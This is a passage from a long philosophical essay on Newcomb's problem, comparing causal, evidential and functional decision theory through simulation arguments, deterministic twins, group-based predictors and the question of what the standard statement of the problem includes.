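Neal thinks that people who hold this view should treat a zombie simulation like a prediction made from groups. He says he won't argue for this, but the causal reasoning is straightforward. The zombie's choice fixes what is in the box before the person decides, and the person knows they aren't making the zombie's choice. The simulation can still give a far more accurate prediction than one made from groups, and for an evidential reasoner the expected value of taking one box rises with that accuracy.

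This causes some trouble for Neal's wider argument. He thinks nearly perfect prediction of human choices is conceivable only with a detailed simulation, and that CDT then recommends taking one box. If he is right, the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing when the predictor is almost never wrong doesn't count against CDT. But somebody who believes in zombie simulations can't give this reply, because they can imagine a predictor that is right 99.99% of the time while they know they are real. They have to either accept that taking both boxes is rational even then or give up CDT.

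Unlike the smell of the carpet, their certainty can't help them choose differently from their simulations, because the zombie goes through the same steps as the person. It produces the thought "I am conscious, so I must be real" and takes both boxes. The predictor therefore leaves the opaque box empty, and the person, who has the same thought and is right, also takes both boxes and gets $1,000. So even if knowing that one is conscious perfectly distinguishes the real agent from the simulation, it doesn't make the predictor less accurate.

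A functionalist will ask why the person should trust a thought that the zombie would also have. The person can answer that their evidence is the experience itself, which the zombie lacks. But if they rely on CDT, they need to be very sure of this answer. Let f be their credence that an accurate simulation would be conscious. Suppose that, if it would be, they are equally likely to be either chooser and would care about the real one. With halfing, s is f/2, which exceeds 1/1001 when f is above about 0.2%. With thirding, s is f/(1 + f), which exceeds 1/1001 when f is above 0.1%. So a causal reasoner who is 99% confident that functionalism is false should still take one box.

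## Can an agent have reason to take one box while certain that it is the real one?

If the person is certain that they are real, CDT recommends taking both boxes, however the predictor works. EDT still recommends taking one, as long as the choice is evidence about the prediction. Some people think there is another reason to take one box, which goes beyond the evidence the choice provides and doesn't depend on being unsure who one is. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith motivates the search for this reason with a story that has no predictor.

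### Deterministic twins

Suppose you are a deterministic computer program that wants money only for itself. The authorities make an exact copy of you, put it far away, and show each of you the same simulated room. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars (cooperate) or take a thousand for yourself (defect).

The payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, with the twin in place of the predictor and cooperating in place of taking one box.

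CDT recommends defecting, because you can't affect what your twin does and defecting gets you $1,000 more either way. If you start out 99% sure that your twin will defect, CDT values cooperating at 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. Carlsmith calls defecting here "totally crazy" and objects that you shouldn't expect either sum. Unless a computer malfunctions, you and your twin will do the same thing, so you will get $1,000,000 or $1,000. Whatever you write on your whiteboard will appear on your twin's, and you would fail to make the boards differ even if offered ten million dollars.

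Uncertainty about which copy you are doesn't lead CDT to cooperate in Carlsmith's twin case. Whichever copy you are, cooperating costs you $1,000 and the million goes to the other twin, whom you don't care about. The uncertainty matters in Newcomb's problem because a simulated agent can fill a box for a person it cares about.

The twins could also know which one they are. Carlsmith gives one twin a blue hat and the other a red one. In another version, the authorities alter the copy's values, so that the original wants to create flourishing utopias and the copy wants to make paperclips. A causal reasoner that knows it has the blue hat defects as before. An evidential reasoner cooperates if the two choices are still correlated closely enough. If the chance that the choices match is the same whether it cooperates or defects, that chance only has to be above 50.05%.

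In a prisoner's dilemma against your copy, wearing a hat that your copy lacks is unlikely to change your decision, but seeing a light that means your copy has already chosen might. Some people who see the light will conclude that it is too late for their choice to matter and defect, although their copies, who saw no light, cooperated. Knowing that you are the real agent in Newcomb's problem is rather like seeing this light, so the evidential argument for taking one box holds only if people who know they are real still tend to choose as predicted.

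Schwarz defends the causal view in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his version, the twins each get five years in prison if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten years. He thinks a selfish twin should confess, and he counts this among the situations where it would be better to be irrational. If we want twins who stay silent, he says, we can change what they care about rather than their decision theory. A twin who minded her clone's sentence as much as her own would never do worse by staying silent, because their combined sentence would be two years instead of ten if her clone stayed silent, and ten years either way if her clone confessed.

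That is good advice for someone designing agents, but Carlsmith stipulates that his twins are selfish. Causal theorists also haven't conceded that determinism refutes their view. In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco answers a dilemma that Adam Elga posed for CDT under determinism, partly by considering how laws of nature serve as predictors.

### Choosing the output of a procedure

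EDT gives the answer Carlsmith wants about the twins, but it may also imply that Susan shouldn't smoke if she feels no telltale craving. Another family of theories is meant to count the correlation with the twin but not the one with the lesion.

Gary Drescher defended the possibility of genuine choice in a deterministic universe in *Good and Real* (2006), and applied his account to Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith borrows from him the idea of practising with play money. After many rounds in which the opaque box was full whenever you took it alone, it would be hard to feel that its contents were unrelated to your choice. A two-boxer can reply that you left $1,000 of play money behind each time. Eliezer Yudkowsky set out a related theory, timeless decision theory, in 2010.

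Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function. The agent should ask, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, call this connection subjunctive dependence. The function has the same output wherever it is computed, for logical rather than causal reasons. A lesion doesn't compute Susan's decision, so she may smoke according to functional decision theory (FDT).

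In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) writes P(S † A) for the probability that the world would be in state S if the agent's algorithm were to output A in the present situation. FDT calculates expected value in the same way as EDT, but with P(S † A) in place of P(S | A).

Suppose an agent is certain that it is real and knows that the predictor ran the same procedure it is now using, on the same inputs. It also knows that a careless assistant then fills the box wrongly 10% of the time.

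1. Suppose the procedure outputs "one box". It also did so in the predictor's computer, so the box is full with probability 0.9. The agent takes it alone, and the expected payoff is $900,000.
2. Suppose the procedure outputs "both boxes". It did that in the predictor's computer too, so the box is full with probability 0.1. The expected payoff is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

These are also EDT's figures for an accuracy of 0.9. The theories come apart when the correlation has another source. Let c be the agent's credence that the predictor's process computes the same decision as its own. Suppose that otherwise the forecast comes from something like the agent's birthplace, and the box is full with probability m whatever the procedure outputs. If the assistant makes no mistakes, then

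- Value of one box = [c + (1 − c) × m] × $1,000,000
- Value of both boxes = (1 − c) × m × $1,000,000 + $1,000
- Advantage of one box = c × $1,000,000 − $1,000.

FDT recommends taking one box when c is above 0.001. If c is zero, it recommends taking both, even if people born in the agent's town almost always choose as predicted.

The formula resembles the one for a causal reasoner that may be simulated, s × $1,000,000 − (1 − s) × $1,000, but s is a credence about who the agent is, while c is a credence about what the predictor did. The causal reasoner influences either the forecast or the real choice, whereas on FDT one output determines both.

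| | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of one box when the agent is equally likely to be real or simulated | $499,500 | $999,000 |
| Advantage of one box when the agent is certain it is real | −$1,000 | $999,000, if the simulation is just as certain |

The figures assume a perfect simulation. The first row also assumes that the agent cares about its real counterpart's money. An agent that is certain it is real doesn't need to care about a counterpart, because its simulation falsely believes that it is real too and chooses as though the money would be its own.

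### What the agent has to recognise

The condition in the last cell of the table rules out some ways of being certain. For example, an agent might be certain it is real because it can smell the carpet and no simulation can. The predictor ran the agent's procedure on a room without a smell, so its forecast doesn't depend on what the procedure outputs when there is a smell. The procedure can output "one box" without the smell and "both boxes" with it. FDT then seems to recommend both boxes to the real agent, as CDT does.

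This assumes that we can vary the procedure's answer to one problem while keeping its answer to another fixed. Schwarz complains that Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether we can. If we can't, he says, FDT will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem.

Someone who thinks simulations are zombies, with no conscious experience, passes the test more easily, because their simulation still reasons as they do. If they take one box because the same reasoning determined the prediction, their simulation took one box too, so the box is full.

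Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox* has an example in which the two kinds of reason are easy to confuse. An automaton wants as many puppies as possible. Box B always holds one. Box A holds three if the predictor's simulation opened only A, and one if it opened both. The automaton therefore gets three puppies by opening only A and two by opening both. The essay argues that a perfect simulation must run the same algorithm on the same inputs, so neither automaton can know which it is, and that both should open only A.

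The shared algorithm is enough to support this conclusion on FDT, since the only possible totals are three and two. CDT supports it only if the automaton has a high enough probability, s, of being the simulation. Opening only A adds two puppies if the automaton is simulated and loses one if it is real, so CDT agrees when 2s > 1 − s, or s > 1/3. If both automata are instead told that they are real and believe it, their inputs still match, but s is zero. FDT still recommends opening only A, while CDT recommends opening both.

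The predictor may not need to simulate anyone in such detail. Nate Soares imagines one called Omicron, who can't work out what you will draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you will take one box. She reasons about your decision procedure, which is much smaller than your mind. Her model of you never feels the wind on its face, so you can be certain that you aren't the model. You can still recognise that she has worked through the same decision.

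Soares says the procedure controls both you and Omicron's forecast. He wouldn't say that *you* control the forecast. Two people who notice that they are in the same simple game may do the same calculation and act alike, without either controlling the other. They would be much less likely to draw the same picture to make a child laugh, because what they drew would depend on all the ways they differ.

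This is awkward for people who haven't made up their minds. Soares accepts that when someone is torn between CDT and its rivals, their choice also depends on things like their temperament and the arguments they have just heard. One reader pointed out that Omicron might know what each theory recommends without knowing which theory this person will adopt, in which case Omicron's prediction would give them no incentive to become a one-boxer. To use FDT's argument, the agent has to believe that the predictor modelled whatever settles its choice, though with the usual prizes a credence of just over one in a thousand is enough.

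### Spohn's causal argument

In a *Synthese* paper, Wolfgang Spohn argues for one-boxing within CDT. An ordinary decision model includes what an act may cause but leaves out what causes the act. Spohn adds the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, which together make up its decision situation. If the predictor responds to the decision situation, then that situation causes both the act and the prediction. The agent can then compare decision situations by their effects. A situation that leads the agent to take one box also leads the predictor to fill that box.

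Cooper and colleagues group Spohn with Drescher, Yudkowsky and Soares because all four place the agent upstream of the prediction in some sense. But Spohn relies on ordinary causes, so his predictor doesn't have to compute anybody's decision. A scan that detects the relevant state of mind would be enough, and the agent can be certain that it is the real one.

A two-boxer can accept this causal story and still ask why an agent standing in front of the boxes should assess the state that leads to its act instead of the act itself. The argument looks strongest if the predictor detects the intention, and much weaker if the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's DNA at birth. Cooper and colleagues note that in the DNA case CDT recommends two-boxing at any time after the agent's birth, even for an agent choosing its policy in advance.

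### Is there a fact about which procedure is running?

MacAskill doubts that there is any objective fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. If the sign means what it means to us, the foreign calculator computes the negative of the right answer, but if its users read the sign the other way round, it computes what ours does. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes here, and whether they run the same algorithm is a matter of interpretation. If so, whether the predictor ran your procedure is also a matter of interpretation, and so is what FDT tells you to do.

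This particular example may not be much of a problem. On either reading, the two displays depend on the same sum, so if we suppose a different answer on one, we should suppose a different answer on the other. Similarly, an agent needs to know how the contents of the box depend on its decision, but not which symbol the predictor's computer uses for "one box".

MacAskill's other example is harder to answer. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, because there are many ways to map its states onto computational ones. Some part of the American economy might therefore match the agent's procedure. If so, an agent who supposes that the procedure gave a different output must also suppose that the economy was different, even though the economy has nothing to do with the boxes. Abram Demski, who defends theories of this kind, replied to MacAskill that a satisfactory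 account of computation shouldn't have this consequence, but agreed that finding one is a major obstacle.

He also thinks other people need such an account. Anyone who believes that suffering depends on which computations occur, whatever hardware they run on, already needs facts about computation. So does a causal reasoner who takes one box because a simulation would be conscious. But this reply won't persuade somebody whose certainty that they are real comes from rejecting functionalism. They need a theory of when two processes compute the same decision, and they can't get one from their theory of mind.

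MacAskill adds that most predictors wouldn't run anything like your procedure. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. He says FDT would then naturally recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing in some of these cases. He also suggests that if 10% of Scots choose as you do because they read the same fairy tale as children, supposing that you chose differently might mean supposing that they did too. But they might be too few to change the forecast.

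MacAskill raises a related worry about sharp boundaries. He imagines a lesion that affects people's choices as well as the contents of their boxes, and then gradually makes the process linking the lesion to the box more like a predictor. At some point FDT must switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski replies that every theory of expected value switches its advice when one option barely overtakes another. That answers the worry if the agent is gradually becoming more confident that the process computes its decision. But MacAskill objects that a tiny physical change could turn a process that doesn't compute the decision into one that does. To answer that, FDT again needs an account of what makes a process compute a decision.

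### Supposing what can't happen

Even an agent that has found its procedure in the predictor's computer must suppose that the procedure gives an output it doesn't actually produce, which Schwarz points out is a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians also suppose falsehoods when they argue by contradiction, but they accept anything that follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the procedure recommended both boxes, the opaque box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares call the right treatment of such suppositions an open problem, and MacAskill calls their theory a promissory note.

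Schwarz suggests replacing the impossible supposition with "I am the kind of agent who takes one box", which could easily be true. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) sketches another version of FDT meant to avoid his and MacAskill's objections. Demski thinks that if an agent is a program in a world that physics describes mathematically, a causal reasoner also has to suppose falsehoods about what a calculation yields. Schwarz disagrees, because he thinks imagining somebody taking one box includes imagining that their decision procedure selected that option.

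MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT doesn't depend on how we solve this problem. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death, and Right is empty but costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put a bomb in Left if and only if she expected you to take Right. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases, and she wrote a note saying she predicted you would take Right. MacAskill says that under FDT you should take Left, because if your procedure output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and there would be no bomb.

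Demski defends taking Left as the better policy. An agent who always takes Right pays $100 each time, while one who always takes Left loses nothing except in one case in a trillion trillion. He says complaining about that case is like complaining about a good bet after losing it.

Whether FDT recommends Left depends on what the simulation saw, as one of MacAskill's readers noticed. If it saw an empty Left box, the bomb is a new input, and you can take Right even though your procedure outputs "Left" when there is no bomb. If it saw a bomb, you may be the simulation. The objection to FDT is strongest if the simulation saw a bomb and was as certain as you are of being real, since FDT then recommends taking Left even though you expect to burn.

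Soares denies that theories like his ever give up a guaranteed payoff. Discussing a similar case, he says that if the predictor is accurate, a critic who objects has imagined an impossible combination of act and circumstances. In his view, an agent that supposes it acts differently should also suppose different circumstances, even if it can see the actual ones. He accepts that a critic could fairly call this view metaphysically wrong.

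## Does accurate prediction show that the agent has been simulated?

CDT recommends one box only to an agent that thinks it may be the simulation, and FDT recommends it only if the predictor computed the agent's decision. The usual statement of Newcomb's problem mentions neither. It says that the predictor has an excellent record. Neal thinks that a good enough record tells us the method:

1. Some people's choices turn on small accidents, such as a chance memory or a broken pencil lead.
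2. A predictor that is right 99.99% of the time must foresee nearly all of these accidents, which takes a detailed simulation of each person's thoughts and surroundings.
3. If functionalism is true, the simulation is conscious and can't tell itself apart from the person.
4. So an agent that knows about the record can't be sure that it is the real one.

To support the second step, Neal argues that a predictor can learn from its records how people with high blood pressure tend to choose, because the records include many such people. But nobody in the records has the same synapses as the person being examined, so the predictor can use synapse-level data only if it understands brains well enough to calculate what that person's brain will do next.

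### Any fact about you

Aaronson's argument starts from the idea that people could base their choice on anything. His character counts the letters in words about a summer camp counsellor. In a similar example from Neal, someone takes one box if the digits of their phone number add up to an even number. To predict these people reliably, the predictor has to know about the counsellor, the phone number and whatever the next person thinks of, and foresee that each person will think of it.

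Neal reports that Aaronson calls Newcomb's problem "you-complete". This is a joke about complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a method for solving it would solve every other problem in the class. A machine that could always predict how many boxes you will take could answer any question about you, because you could make your choice depend on the answer.

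This shows what a predictor would need to be right about everybody, whatever they did. But its record covers only what people actually did. If hardly anyone consults their phone number when choosing, a predictor that knows nothing about phone numbers can still be very accurate. Success with people who were trying to be unpredictable would be much better evidence of a detailed model than success with people who took both boxes because the money was either already there or not.

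In *Prisoners Dilemma* (1979), Lewis called simulation the "potentially predictive process par excellence." But he thought that Newcomb's problem requires only some process, not necessarily a replica, whose outcome could warrant a prediction, and that this process may take place before, during or after the choice. He counted each prisoner in a Prisoner's Dilemma as a simulation of the other, good enough for the purpose even if not very accurate, though a prisoner doesn't normally wonder which of the two she is.

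### What a predictor can do with groups

When the philosopher Robert Stalnaker first heard of Newcomb's problem, he thought that almost everyone would take both boxes. If so, the predictor could be right about 90% of the time by always forecasting two-boxing. Stalnaker later admitted that he was wrong about how people choose, but he was right that overall accuracy means little if nearly everyone chooses alike. For this reason, Neal requires the predictor to be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers. A predictor can also meet that requirement by sorting people into groups, without simulating them.

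Suppose there are two groups of equal size. In the first, 80% of people take one box, and in the second, 20% do. The predictor knows only which group each person belongs to. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the first group and two-boxing for everyone in the second, so it is right about 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers.

| | Average for one-boxers | Average for two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
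| First group (box full) | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Second group (box empty) | $0 | $1,000 |
| Everyone | $800,000 | $201,000 |

One-boxers win about four times as much overall, but within each group two-boxers win $1,000 more. This is an example of Simpson's paradox. One-boxers are richer because most of them belong to the first group, and taking one box doesn't move anybody into it. Neal's case for taking both boxes against this kind of predictor relies on the same causal point. An evidential reasoner that doesn't know its group will still take one box, and can defend that choice as Ahmed did against Pollock.

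If a predictor relies only on which group a person belongs to, its accuracy for each group can't exceed the share of members who make the most common choice. To reach 99.99% accuracy, it would need groups in which only one person in 10,000 chooses differently from the rest.

A predictor can be highly accurate without simulating anyone if one choice is rare. In one of Neal's examples, a tenth of the population belong to a group in which 40% take one box, and nobody outside the group ever does. The predictor forecasts one-boxing for a random 94% of the group and two-boxing for everyone else, and is right about 94% of one-boxers and 94% of two-boxers. It needs to know only whether each person belongs to the group. If the group were only a thousandth of the population, the same method would reach 99.94%. But if one outsider in 10,000 took one box, the predictor in this second case would be right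 about only 80% of one-boxers. People whose choices depend on something like a broken pencil could easily reduce its accuracy.

Neal argues that a predictor of this sort is enough for a genuine Newcomb problem, and that somebody with enough money and few scruples could build one today. Twenty yes-or-no facts about each person would give over a million groups, and counting how people in each group choose would take hundreds of millions of participants. A statistical model that considers the facts and the choice only in pairs needs just 231 numbers. The builder would also have to deceive the first subjects, because people's answers to hypothetical questions don't reliably predict what they would do. The builder could claim that the predictor already has the hoped-for accuracy, and perhaps bribe people to pose as past participants.

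The participants also need to believe that the prediction will probably match their own choice. Neal calculates what they should believe if the overall accuracy is 0.7 and they have no idea how each group tends to choose. Someone who knows they belong to a group that makes up 80% of the population should estimate the accuracy for themselves at about 0.72, and someone in the other group at about 0.63. If the two groups are equally large, a participant with a private trait that only a fifth of people share should estimate it at about 0.56. These figures don't meet Neal's strict independence condition, but each is the same for either choice and above 0.5005, so EDT still recommends one box, while CDT recommends both.

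Neal also describes an "impersonal" problem, in which the predictor doesn't examine individuals. It samples adults in Toronto to find out what proportion take one box, then fills everybody's opaque box if most do and nobody's if most don't. Participants know that the proportion is either 80% or 20%, and think both equally likely. A participant who considers themselves typical and decides to take one box should then be 80% confident that the opaque box is full, so EDT recommends taking one box. But either everybody finds a million or nobody does, so two-boxers always leave $1,000 richer than one-boxers. Neal hopes this will make the causal argument easier to accept in the standard problem. One-boxers can reply that in the standard problem they leave richer on average. Either way, EDT and CDT can recommend different choices even when the predictor has never examined the agent.

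### How settled are people's choices?

Suppose a crude model is always right about people whose minds are settled, who make up a proportion h of participants. The others might as well be tossing a coin. The model's accuracy is then

h + (1 − h)/2 = (1 + h)/2.

The crude model has to guess about waverers, so it can reach 99.99% accuracy only if at most one participant in 5,000 wavers. The proportion is probably higher, since some of Gardner's correspondents planned to change their minds at the last minute. So 99.99% accuracy is fairly strong evidence of simulation. Accuracy of 99% is much weaker evidence, because the crude model could be right about 98 people in 100 and guess about the other two. An agent that has never been tempted to take both boxes may well be one of the 98.

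There is little evidence about how settled people's views on Newcomb's problem are. Spohn thinks that considering the problem only reveals a view the person already had, which would make their choice easier for a crude model to predict. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. The rule that Shafir and Tversky found was far less than 99% accurate.

People's choices may also depend on what they think of the predictor. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) describes a Newcomb experiment with 1,305 participants, in which an AI system was the predictor and participants weren't told how reliable it was. The researchers found that belief in its predictive authority could change how people reasoned and lead them to give up the guaranteed reward. A fixed trait is therefore a less useful guide to somebody's choice, but people may be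 easier to predict if most of them respond to that belief in the same way.

Neal considers a related difficulty, which is that telling people how accurate his predictor is might change its accuracy. If people hear that it is 70% accurate, they might choose in ways that reduce its accuracy to 65%, and if they hear 65%, it might fall to 60%. He expects that some claimed accuracy above 50.05% would be true when people believed it, but says this is an empirical question.

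If a coarse model is enough for accurate prediction, the agent may have no reason to think it could be the model. A table of weights for schooling and blood pressure, for example, doesn't deliberate, so an agent deliberating about the two boxes knows it isn't the table. Functionalists can agree, because the table's states do hardly any of what a mind's states do. The answer is less clear for a model that works through the same arguments as the person but leaves out details such as a headache or the colour of the carpet, because functionalism doesn't specify how much detail a mind needs.

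### Could the agent be the prediction itself?

Cooper and colleagues suggest that perhaps the agent should think it might be the prediction even if nobody simulated the agent. One of their justifications is that whether an agent identifies with something should depend only on how that thing behaves or functions. If the agent believes the prediction will match its choice, it could then treat the prediction as an exact copy of itself.

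With a predictor that is 75% accurate, their method can be applied as follows. The agent gives a credence of ½ to being the prediction. It supposes that, if it is, taking one box raises the chance of a full box from 25% to 75%. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then

½ × $500,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $249,500.

The proposal is meant to help with cases like Carlsmith's, in which the twins wear different hats and know which twin they are. In Cooper and colleagues' version, the twins wear differently coloured shoes, and each could give some credence to being the twin who wears the other colour.

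This is a strange thing for the twin to believe. It might lead to a better policy, but the twin's evidence is against it. Matching the agent's behaviour is also a very weak test of whether something simulates the agent, because even a forecast on a slip of paper can match the choice. So can the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, which is mostly present in people who smoke and absent in people who don't. If Susan, the agent in that problem, thought that she might be the lesion and that her choice would determine whether it was there, CDT could recommend that she give up smoking, and causal theorists would lose their clearest case against EDT.

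A defender could limit the proposal to processes that carry out some of the agent's reasoning. That would exclude the lesion and the slip of paper, but also a forecast based on somebody's birthplace. The agent could then no longer infer from accuracy alone that it might be the prediction.

Cooper and colleagues' methods also require the predictor's behaviour to vary smoothly with the agent's policy. Nozick's rule that the box is empty if the agent randomises breaks this requirement, because even the slightest chance of two-boxing empties the box. Cooper and colleagues prove that, if such jumps are allowed, no theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions always lets CDT endorse the best policy. The conditions are that the theory gives some credence to being each exact copy of the agent that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

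One of their mathematical examples describes a predictor that couldn't work by simulating choices. Let p be the agent's probability of taking one box, and suppose the predictor fills the box with probability 4p(1 − p). An agent that tosses a fair coin always finds the million, and an agent that always takes both boxes never does. If the predictor ran any fixed number of simulations, the coin-tosser's simulations might all take both boxes, and then the predictor couldn't tell the two agents apart. It would have to find out p in another way, such as from a scan.

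### Can anyone copy a brain?

In classical physics, a predictor could measure the position and velocity of every molecule in a person's body as precisely as it liked, and calculate what would happen next. Quantum mechanics doesn't allow this. By the no-cloning theorem, nothing can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original.

The predictor also has to simulate the room, since a person's surroundings affect their thoughts, and isolate it from everything outside. Neal notes that if the computer were too slow to finish before the person starts deliberating, the predictor could in theory use a strong gravitational field to slow time for the person, though he calls such methods "utterly impractical".

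Very accurate prediction could still be possible if thought depends only on coarse features of the brain. Neal says nobody knows whether it does. He thinks we could probably, in principle, create a conscious being quite similar to the participant, even if it would sometimes choose differently.

Aaronson considers it a big unsolved scientific question whether quantum mechanics limits our ability to scan, copy and predict brains, and he thinks known physics is compatible with either answer. He also distinguishes ordinary randomness, where the odds are known, from a stronger kind of unpredictability, where no outside observer can work out even the odds. Radioactive decay is random in the ordinary sense, because physicists know the odds that an atom will decay but can't say when it will. Brains might be unpredictable in the stronger sense. If a person has a known 70% chance of taking one box,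 a predictor can forecast that choice and expect to be right 70% of the time, but if nobody can know the odds, the predictor can't calculate how accurate it will be.

If Neal is right about what is possible, an agent might have reason to think it was simulated even if the predictor's record was unremarkable. If brains can't be copied in enough detail, a nearly perfect record suggests that the participants' choices didn't depend on the detail a copy would lack.

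### Programs that anyone can copy

Digital computers avoid most of these difficulties. Engineers design them so that other machines can copy their state exactly, despite the quantum processes in the hardware. If a program gets no input from the outside world, a predictor can run a duplicate on a faster computer and know the choice before the original starts.

A predictor that can copy a program can easily simulate it, but an accurate forecast doesn't show that it did, because it could also have read the program. If the first instruction is to take one box and stop, the predictor doesn't need to run it. The predictors in Slepnev's model searched for proofs instead of running simulations. But if a program is long and convoluted, running it may be the quickest way to find out what it does.

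Neal treats this as a different problem because he takes Newcomb's problem to be about how humans should decide, and he doesn't assume that the right choice for an artificial intelligence would be the same. Exact copying also raises a question about minds. A person and an imperfect simulation differ in many small ways, so a functionalist can easily count them as two conscious beings. Neal asks whether identical runs of a program are two beings or one, and that question has no easy answer. Aaronson asks the same about people who might one day upload themselves and make trillions of perfect copies.

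With the usual prizes, a causal reasoner that knows about the duplicate and cares about the original's money should take one box, whether the original and the duplicate are two minds or one. If they are one mind, the causal advantage of taking one box is $999,000 instead of $499,500, because a single choice determines both what goes in the box and which boxes the original takes.

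## Do these variants need information that the standard statement leaves out?

Neal treats the case of programs that anyone can copy as a different problem from Newcomb's. A two-boxer could say the same about people whom a predictor can simulate. Whether that is justified depends on what the standard statement contains.

In Nozick's short version in Gardner's column, the agent has enormous confidence in a Being that has correctly predicted the agent's choices in many other situations, and many other people's choices in this one. We may imagine the Being as the alien graduate student who measures brains, or as God. The Being makes its prediction, puts the million in the box or doesn't, "and then you choose". Nozick adds, "You know these facts, he knows you know them and so on."

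The standard statement gives the prizes, the Being's record, the order of events and what the agent knows. It leaves out the method of prediction, which would presumably be very different if the Being were God than if it were a student with instruments. It also leaves out when the Being gathers its information. Some of Gardner's correspondents noticed this and said they would take both boxes if the Being had made its prediction before they began to consider the problem.

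The agent's knowledge of the order of events is a problem for the simulation argument. If the agent knows that the predictor has already acted, it knows that it isn't the simulation, and CDT recommends taking both boxes.

### Longer lists of conditions

In *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, Gallow finds that the contributors use the name "Newcomb's problem" inconsistently. In his own version, an evil genius scanned the agent's brain several years ago and has since written the agent a large or a small cheque, depending on whether she predicted that the agent would hand her £1,000. She is right about 60% of the time, both about people who pay and about people who don't. This version specifies the timing and accuracy of her prediction but not how she derived it from the scan, so she could have run a simulation.

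The philosopher James M. Joyce gives five conditions. The first is that each possible act has an associated brain state, and the agent is certain that it will perform the act if and only if it was in that state earlier. The second is that the agent believes the prediction correlates with the earlier brain state. Neal has his own conditions that correspond to the other three: the predictor must fill the boxes before the choice and can't change them later, the agent's estimate of the predictor's accuracy must meet the independence condition, and the agent must be free to reconsider.

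Neal thinks Joyce's first two conditions restrict the predictor's method too much, because the predictor could use people's library records instead of examining their brains. He adds that examining a brain state wouldn't be enough for highly reliable prediction. The certainty in the first condition would also exclude the people in his examples whose choice depends on a pencil lead that breaks after the examination.

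Neal's own list has thirteen conditions. Several simply make the story definite. The participants are human, for instance, and the predictor belongs to the physical world and can't see the future. Three of the others matter for simulations:

- While deliberating, participants believe they know everything about the set-up except the prediction itself, on evidence so strong that they ignore the possibility of a mistake.
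- Their thoughts while deliberating can't affect what is in the opaque box.
- They care only about the money they get themselves in this one episode.

Neal admits that someone who might be a simulation could count as violating the first of these conditions, because they can't be confident that the predictor has already dealt with the real boxes. If we apply the condition strictly, he says, a Newcomb problem with very accurate predictions is impossible. He is willing to relax it and discuss simulation cases as valid problems, but he doesn't insist that they are.

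The other two conditions are also in doubt. A simulated participant's thoughts do affect the box, and the simulated participant never gets any money, so it must have some other motive for taking one box. A defender can reply that the conditions describe the real participant, whose thoughts come too late to affect the box. This reply defends the second condition but not the first, because the real participant also doubts that they are real. It doesn't defend the third either, because the argument works only if the real participant has wishes that would lead them, if simulated, to help somebody else get the money.

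### A different problem, or the same problem with a method?

The case for calling it a different problem is that the causal argument relies almost entirely on the premise that the box is already full or empty. If the agent doubts this premise, the story doesn't test what a causal reasoner should do when it is true. Bermúdez, another contributor to the collection, would also call it a different problem, but for a different reason. As Gallow explains, Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if EDT and CDT disagree about it. In the basic simulation case, both theories favor taking one box, so by his definition it isn't a Newcomb problem. If the agent is selfish, the theories disagree again, and the case may become one.

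The case for calling the simulation variant the same problem is that Nozick invited readers to imagine a method of prediction, and simulation is one. The real events also happen in the order he describes. But the real person has no way of knowing that this describes their own position. A storyteller can write "you know these facts", but the predictor would have to give its simulation the same assurance, which would be false for the simulation.

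So if functionalism is true and the agent knows the predictor's method, the story can't include both a faithful simulation and an agent with good reason to think it is real. Nozick's text allows a simulation but doesn't require one, whereas it states outright that the agent knows the facts. Read literally, the text therefore favours the view that the simulation case is a different problem.

On that reading, one-boxers who appeal to a nearly perfect predictor need a method that would make it that accurate without giving the agent any reason to suspect that the agent is a simulation. Neal thinks no such method is conceivable for human choices, though a cruder model might be enough if most people's choices are settled.

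### What the simulation argument adds

The argument that CDT recommends taking one box requires five pieces of information besides the boxes, the prizes and the predictor's record. The standard statement states none of these and clearly implies only one.

| Added assumption | In the standard statement? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor runs a simulation | Omitted, but permitted | Nozick leaves the method to the reader |
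| The agent knows how many simulations there are and how the predictor uses them | Omitted | A good record doesn't reveal the number |
| The agent can't tell whether it is real | Omitted, and denied on a literal reading | The agent is supposed to know that the predictor has already acted |
| The simulated agent wants the real one to have the money | Omitted | Neal's conditions exclude concern for other participants' winnings |
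| The simulation sees what the real agent will see | Implied, if the box is opaque | The predictor has to forecast a choice made without seeing inside |

The predictor's accuracy gives some support to the third assumption, because an agent that recognised it was real and acted on that knowledge would make the predictor less accurate. Leaving out the last assumption is a serious problem only when both boxes are transparent.

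The number of simulations may look like a harmless detail, because more of them make the agent more likely to be one. But each simulated choice may then have less influence. In one of Neal's examples, the predictor runs three simulations, with some random variation between them, and goes by the majority. The agent takes one box with probability p and expects the others to do the same. It has a 1/4 chance of being the real one. If it is a simulation, its choice matters only when the other two disagree, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p). So

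Causal advantage of one box = ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − ¼ × $1,000.

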